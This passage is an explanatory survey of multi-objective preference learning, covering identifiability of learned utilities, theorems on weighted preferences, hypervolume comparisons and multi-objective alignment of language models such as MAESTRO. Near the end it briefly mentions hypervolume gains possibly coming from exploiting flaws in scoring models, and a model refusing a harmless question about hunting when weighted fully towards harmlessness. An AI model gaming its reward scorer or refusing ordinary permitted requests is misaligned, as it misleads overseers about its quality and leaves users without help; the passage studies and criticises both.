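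With two objectives, the designer can find the lowest loss by solving one convex problem for each possible combination of signs of δ₁ − δ₂ across the pairs labelled incomparable, then keeping the best result. This works because D(δ) depends on the size of δ₁ − δ₂, so its graph is V-shaped, and fixing the signs makes the loss convex. For a fixed number of features, the number of problems is polynomial in the number of comparisons, but the degree of the polynomial grows with the number of features. With 1,000 incomparable pairs and 25 features, there could be more than 10^40 problems. For three objectives, Drago and colleagues leave an efficient method as an open question.

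Even unlimited data would leave some questions open, because the labels depend only on the total difference and on D(δ). If the comparisons are varied enough, they determine the total utility of every trajectory, apart from a constant. They don't determine γ, since a larger γ combined with smaller conflicts gives the same probabilities. Suppose the robot's true scores go with γ = 0.5, but the designer sets γ to 2.5. The learned scores then keep the same totals but have only a fifth of the conflict:

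| Trajectory | True scores (γ = 0.5) | Learned scores (γ = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10, 0) | (6, 4) |
| Careful | (0, 10) | (4, 6) |
| Middling | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Poor | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

The scores in both columns predict the same labels for every pair, but in the second, Fast dominates Middling, so Middling is no longer on the front. The labels alone therefore don't determine which deliveries are non-dominated. Setting γ too low can cause the opposite error, where dominated options appear on the front. With two objectives and β = 0, one reasonable convention is to set γ to about 0.71, because one trajectory then dominates another in the learned scores when the expert is more likely to say "better" than "incomparable".

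With two objectives, comparisons determine the utilities except for the scale of conflict and which objective is which, so the designer may not know which is speed and which is care. With three or more, a continuous family of rotations and reflections also changes the utilities without changing the probability of any comparison label. Suppose the objectives are speed, care and quiet, and one delivery is a point faster than another but otherwise identical, so the difference in their scores is (1, 0, 0). A 30-degree rotation around the line of equal scores turns this difference into about (0.91, 0.33, −0.24), which has the same total and the same D(δ). The faster delivery dominates in the true scores, but in the learned scores it appears to be worse on quiet and so doesn't dominate.

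### Which part of the front is recovered

The learned utilities are still useful for finding policies. Drago and colleagues consider policies that maximize some weighted sum of the objectives, and they assume that the learned utilities match the expert's label probabilities exactly and that γ is not too low. The policies that are optimal under equal weights are then the same for the true and the learned utilities, whatever the number of objectives. Beyond equal weights, the guarantee depends on that number:

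- With two objectives, every policy that is optimal for positive learned weights is on the true front. If γ is correct, the learned utilities give every policy that is optimal for some true weights. If γ is too high, they miss some. In the example with γ = 2.5, the designer finds only policies that are optimal when speed has between 40% and 60% of the true weight.
- With three objectives, the guarantee of Pareto optimality holds for weights close enough to equal, which make up about 60% of all possible weightings. For the rest, no other policy can be better on every objective by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective.
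- With four objectives, the region with a full guarantee shrinks to about 30% of weightings, and there is no useful bound outside it.

Drago and colleagues conjecture that four labels can identify only a limited number of objectives, regardless of the model. With many objectives, the most secure result is therefore a ranking by total utility and the policy that is optimal under it, which is the result supporters of a single optimum want.

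The experiment illustrates the theory on a five-by-five grid. The agent moves for 20 steps and has up to three objectives: reach the bottom-right cell, stay near the top row and avoid cells next to obstacles. In each of ten runs, a simulated expert labelled 5,000 pairs of trajectories according to the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model itself. The learner also knew the correct γ.

With two objectives, the learner recovered the reward for the target cell almost exactly and the reward for the top row up to a constant. With three objectives, it wrongly assigned part of the obstacle penalty to the other two and gave the top-row objective a positive reward at the target. The theory predicts these errors. The test doesn't show whether people answer as the model assumes, because none of the labels came from people.

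### Asking the expert for more

Other methods avoid much of this ambiguity by asking more structured questions. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) introduces a method in which an expert compares two segments of behaviour under stated weights. For example, the expert might judge which delivery is better if speed counts for 60% and care for 40%. The learner fits a vector of rewards by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to their weighted sum. At these weights, Fast is worth 6 and Careful 4, so the expert should prefer Fast about 88% of the time.

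Each weighting gives a total order, so the expert needs no "incomparable" label, and the loss is again convex in the utility differences. But the expert has to apply numerical weights to trajectories that may have no obvious numbers attached. Drago and colleagues object that this requires people to quantify each objective first. For example, an overseer who can't say how much care a delivery shows will find it hard to give care a 40% weight.

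A designer can also collect feedback on each objective separately. According to Drago and colleagues, existing methods collect separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, or feedback on different categories of error in a language model's answers.

| Question about a pair | Answers per pair | What the designer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Is one better, or are they equal or incomparable? | One | The total, and with two objectives also their conflict, up to its scale |
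| Which is better under these weights? | One per weighting | Each objective |
| Which is better on this objective? | One per objective | Each objective |

Asking about each objective separately seems better when the objectives have names. If the expert says that Fast is faster and Careful is more careful, the designer can infer that neither dominates. The scale of each objective may remain uncertain, but stretching it doesn't change the Pareto front. The designer has to name the criteria for the expert anyway, so asking separately is usually possible. The four-label question needs fewer answers and may suit an expert who can sense a conflict between objectives but can't judge each one separately.

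### The theorems on stated weights

Mu and colleagues prove four theorems that assume a teacher who answers every question correctly. The first two concern a procedure that goes through a grid of weightings and keeps the best policies for each. According to these theorems, every policy it keeps is on the Pareto front if the segments are long enough, and it finds the whole front if the front is convex.

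The first claim needs an exception for zero weights. If all the weight is on speed, Fast ties with a delivery that scores (10, 5), and the procedure keeps both, even though that delivery dominates Fast. The proofs also assume that a policy optimal for one weighting is optimal for all nearby weightings. This fails in the robot example at equal weights, where Fast and Careful tie but any change in the weights makes one of them worse. A fine enough grid may still find every policy that is optimal over a range of weights. With steps of 10%, the grid has 11 weightings for two objectives and 3,003 for six.

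The third theorem is the stronger claim that preferences under the single-objective weightings alone, one for each objective, are enough to find any Pareto front, including a non-convex one. The procedure compares every pair of policies and eliminates one if the other is strictly better on every objective.

This procedure can find Middling, which no weighted sum can. But one policy Pareto-dominates another if it is strictly better on at least one objective and no worse on the others. Fast+ and Fast tie on care, so the procedure keeps both, even though Fast+ dominates Fast. The theorem as stated is therefore false under the usual definition of a Pareto front. The designer could fix this by using ordinary Pareto dominance, provided the teacher reports ties reliably. Mu and colleagues use a single label for ties and ambiguous judgements, so the designer would have to split it into two.

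This procedure has two further practical problems. It compares one segment from each policy, so chance can make a worse policy look better. It also checks every pair of policies, and a robot with 10 states and 4 actions has more than 500 billion pairs, even counting only the million or so policies that always take the same action in the same state.

The fourth theorem is that maximizing the learned reward gives the teacher's optimal policy if that reward ranks all segments as the teacher does. This holds if each policy always produces the same trajectory, but it can fail in an uncertain environment, where ranking trajectories isn't enough to rank policies.

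### Tests with a scripted teacher

In their experiments, Mu and colleagues replaced the ideal teacher with a program that used the task's true rewards to answer without error. Their learner applied Envelope Q-Learning, an existing multi-objective method, to learned rewards, and they compared it with the same method applied to the true rewards. Both relied on weighted sums, so the experiments don't test the claim about non-convex fronts.

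| Task | Objectives | Learned rewards compared with true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Treasure value, time | Similar average utility |
| Fruit Tree | Six nutrients | Similar average utility, larger hypervolume |
| Resource Gathering | Gold, gem, survival | Average utility close to optimal, smaller hypervolume |
| Energy storage | Electricity cost, battery life | Higher average utility, similar hypervolume |
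| Motorway driving | Speed, lane position, no collisions | Higher on both measures |

Here average utility is the weighted return averaged over random weightings, and hypervolume measures the whole front. The results are averages over five runs.

Learned rewards can't contain more information about a task than the true rewards that produced the teacher's answers, so where the learned rewards did better, they must have been easier to optimize. In the driving task, for example, the baseline's performance rose, fell sharply and then slowly recovered. Mu and colleagues suggest that the baseline first learned to drive too aggressively.

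A human teacher would also struggle to give enough answers. Each round covered 300 pairs under 10 weightings, which required 3,000 answers, and there were many rounds. The experiments show that the optimization works when feedback is accurate and easy to collect in large amounts.

### Computing and approximating the front

An agent that has a reward for each objective still has to compute the policies, and the front can be enormous. Suppose the robot can gain one point of either speed or care at its first step, two points at its second, four at its third, and so on. Every course of action then earns the same total but divides it differently between speed and care, so none dominates another. After 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 possible results, all of them on the front.

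A designer rarely needs every policy on the front. If speed and care are valuable in proportion to their scores, a convex coverage set contains only the two extremes. If the designer knows less about the utility, about ten evenly spaced policies are enough to approximate every result on the front to within 5% of each objective's range. More objectives require more policies because the front spreads out in more directions.

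Evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced policies. The original robot, for example, switches straight from Careful to Fast at equal weights. Training a separate policy for each weighting is also wasteful. Mu and colleagues instead train a single neural network that takes both the weights and the current state as inputs. An operator of their energy system could raise the weight on cost when electricity is expensive, without retraining. The network can reuse what it learns across weightings, but it may perform poorly for some of them or choose the same actions whatever the weights are.

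To compare such methods, researchers often use hypervolume, which is the size of the region that a set of policies dominates, measured from a reference point worse than all of them. With two objectives, it is an area. Take (−1, −1) as the reference point for the robot:

- Fast covers a rectangle 11 wide and 1 high, with area 11.
- Careful covers a rectangle 1 wide and 11 high, also with area 11.
- The two overlap in a square of area 1, so together they cover 21.
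- Middling covers a square of area 25, of which 9 is already covered. It adds 16, for a total of 37.

Adding Middling therefore raises hypervolume but not average utility under weighted sums. Over 11 evenly spaced weights on speed from 0 to 1, the better of Fast and Careful at each weight averages 7.7, and adding Middling does not change that average.

The choice of reference point can change which method wins. Suppose one method finds only Fast and Careful, and another finds only Middling. With the reference point at (−1, −1), Middling wins by 25 to 21, but at (−2, −2), Fast and Careful win by 44 to 36. Some studies base the reference point on the worst scores among all the methods they compare, so adding a poor method can reverse the ranking of two others.

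### Fronts for language models

Researchers now often test these methods on language models, usually with named objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The simplest approach trains one model per weighting of the objectives. Rewarded Soups reduces the training needed by training one model per objective and averaging the models' parameters according to the chosen weighting. Bone Soups (2025) trains its models on unequal mixtures of the objectives before averaging them. Both assume that averaging parameters gives a good compromise in behaviour.

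Other methods train a single model on many weightings, which the designer has to draw from some distribution. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) found that the best distribution depends on the objectives. Weights near the middle worked well for trading harmlessness against helpfulness. With humour and helpfulness, these weights made the front collapse, and weights near the extremes restored it. They report that MO-ODPO, a 2025 method, also needed different distributions on different benchmarks.

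Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training. It states the weights in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and repeats three steps:

1. Draw weightings, have the model answer prompts under them, and score each answer on every objective.
2. Shift the distribution towards the weightings with the lowest weighted scores.
3. Draw new weightings from the updated distribution and train the model to increase its weighted score on them.

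The second step acts as an adversary that looks for the weightings the model serves worst. Formally, the model's parameters θ and the distribution's parameters α solve

max over θ of min over α of the expected value of w · J(w)

where w is a weighting drawn from the distribution and J(w) lists the model's average score on each objective when the prompt states w. In practice, the adversary uses each answer's approximate rank within its batch, so that an objective with larger numbers doesn't dominate.

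A low weighted score doesn't always mean the model can improve. The delivery robot can score 10 when all the weight is on one objective but only 5 at equal weights, so the adversary would keep returning to equal weights even if the robot already had the best policy for every weighting. Looking for the largest shortfall from the best achievable score would be more precise, but finding that score would require training a separate model for each weighting.

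Lee and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, with a fixed scoring model for each objective. The baselines included Rewards-in-Context, which puts target scores in the prompt, and Panacea, which builds the weights into the network's layers. The table gives average hypervolume over five runs, along with the training time for the harmless-helpful task:

| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good and faithful summaries | GPU hours |
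|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 9.0 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 18.5 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 20.4 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 20.1 |

Training a separate model for each of the 11 test weightings took 102 GPU hours, or about nine each. MAESTRO therefore takes about as many GPU hours as training for a single weighting. On the harmless-helpful task, MAESTRO's lowest weighted score across the 11 weightings was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best baseline in the table.

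MAESTRO's advantage on the first two tasks is much larger than the variation between runs. On summaries, its lead over Bone Soups is only 0.008, and its results have a standard deviation of 0.11, so the two methods are effectively tied. Bone Soups also did better on the worst-served weighting for summaries. Lee and colleagues note that the two summary scores are nearly independent, which leaves little trade-off to learn.

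Gains in hypervolume could come from exploiting flaws in the scoring models, so Lee and colleagues rescored the harmless-helpful answers with models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context did much worse than before. The team also trained a model on one pair of objectives and tested it on another by changing only the prompt. Its answers covered four to five times the range of the prompted base model's answers, so it had learned something general about following stated weights.

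Some of the trade-offs are less useful than one would expect from their scores. When a user asked which animals they could hunt for fun, the model listed several if all the weight was on helpfulness. At equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised checking local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. The refusal may score well on harmlessness, but few users would choose it.

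The helpfulness and harmlessness scores in these experiments came from models trained on separate sets of comparisons, and the humour score came from a classifier that labels text as humorous or not. Asking about each objective separately in this way requires someone to decide in advance which objectives matter. None of the experiments learned its objectives from "incomparable" answers.
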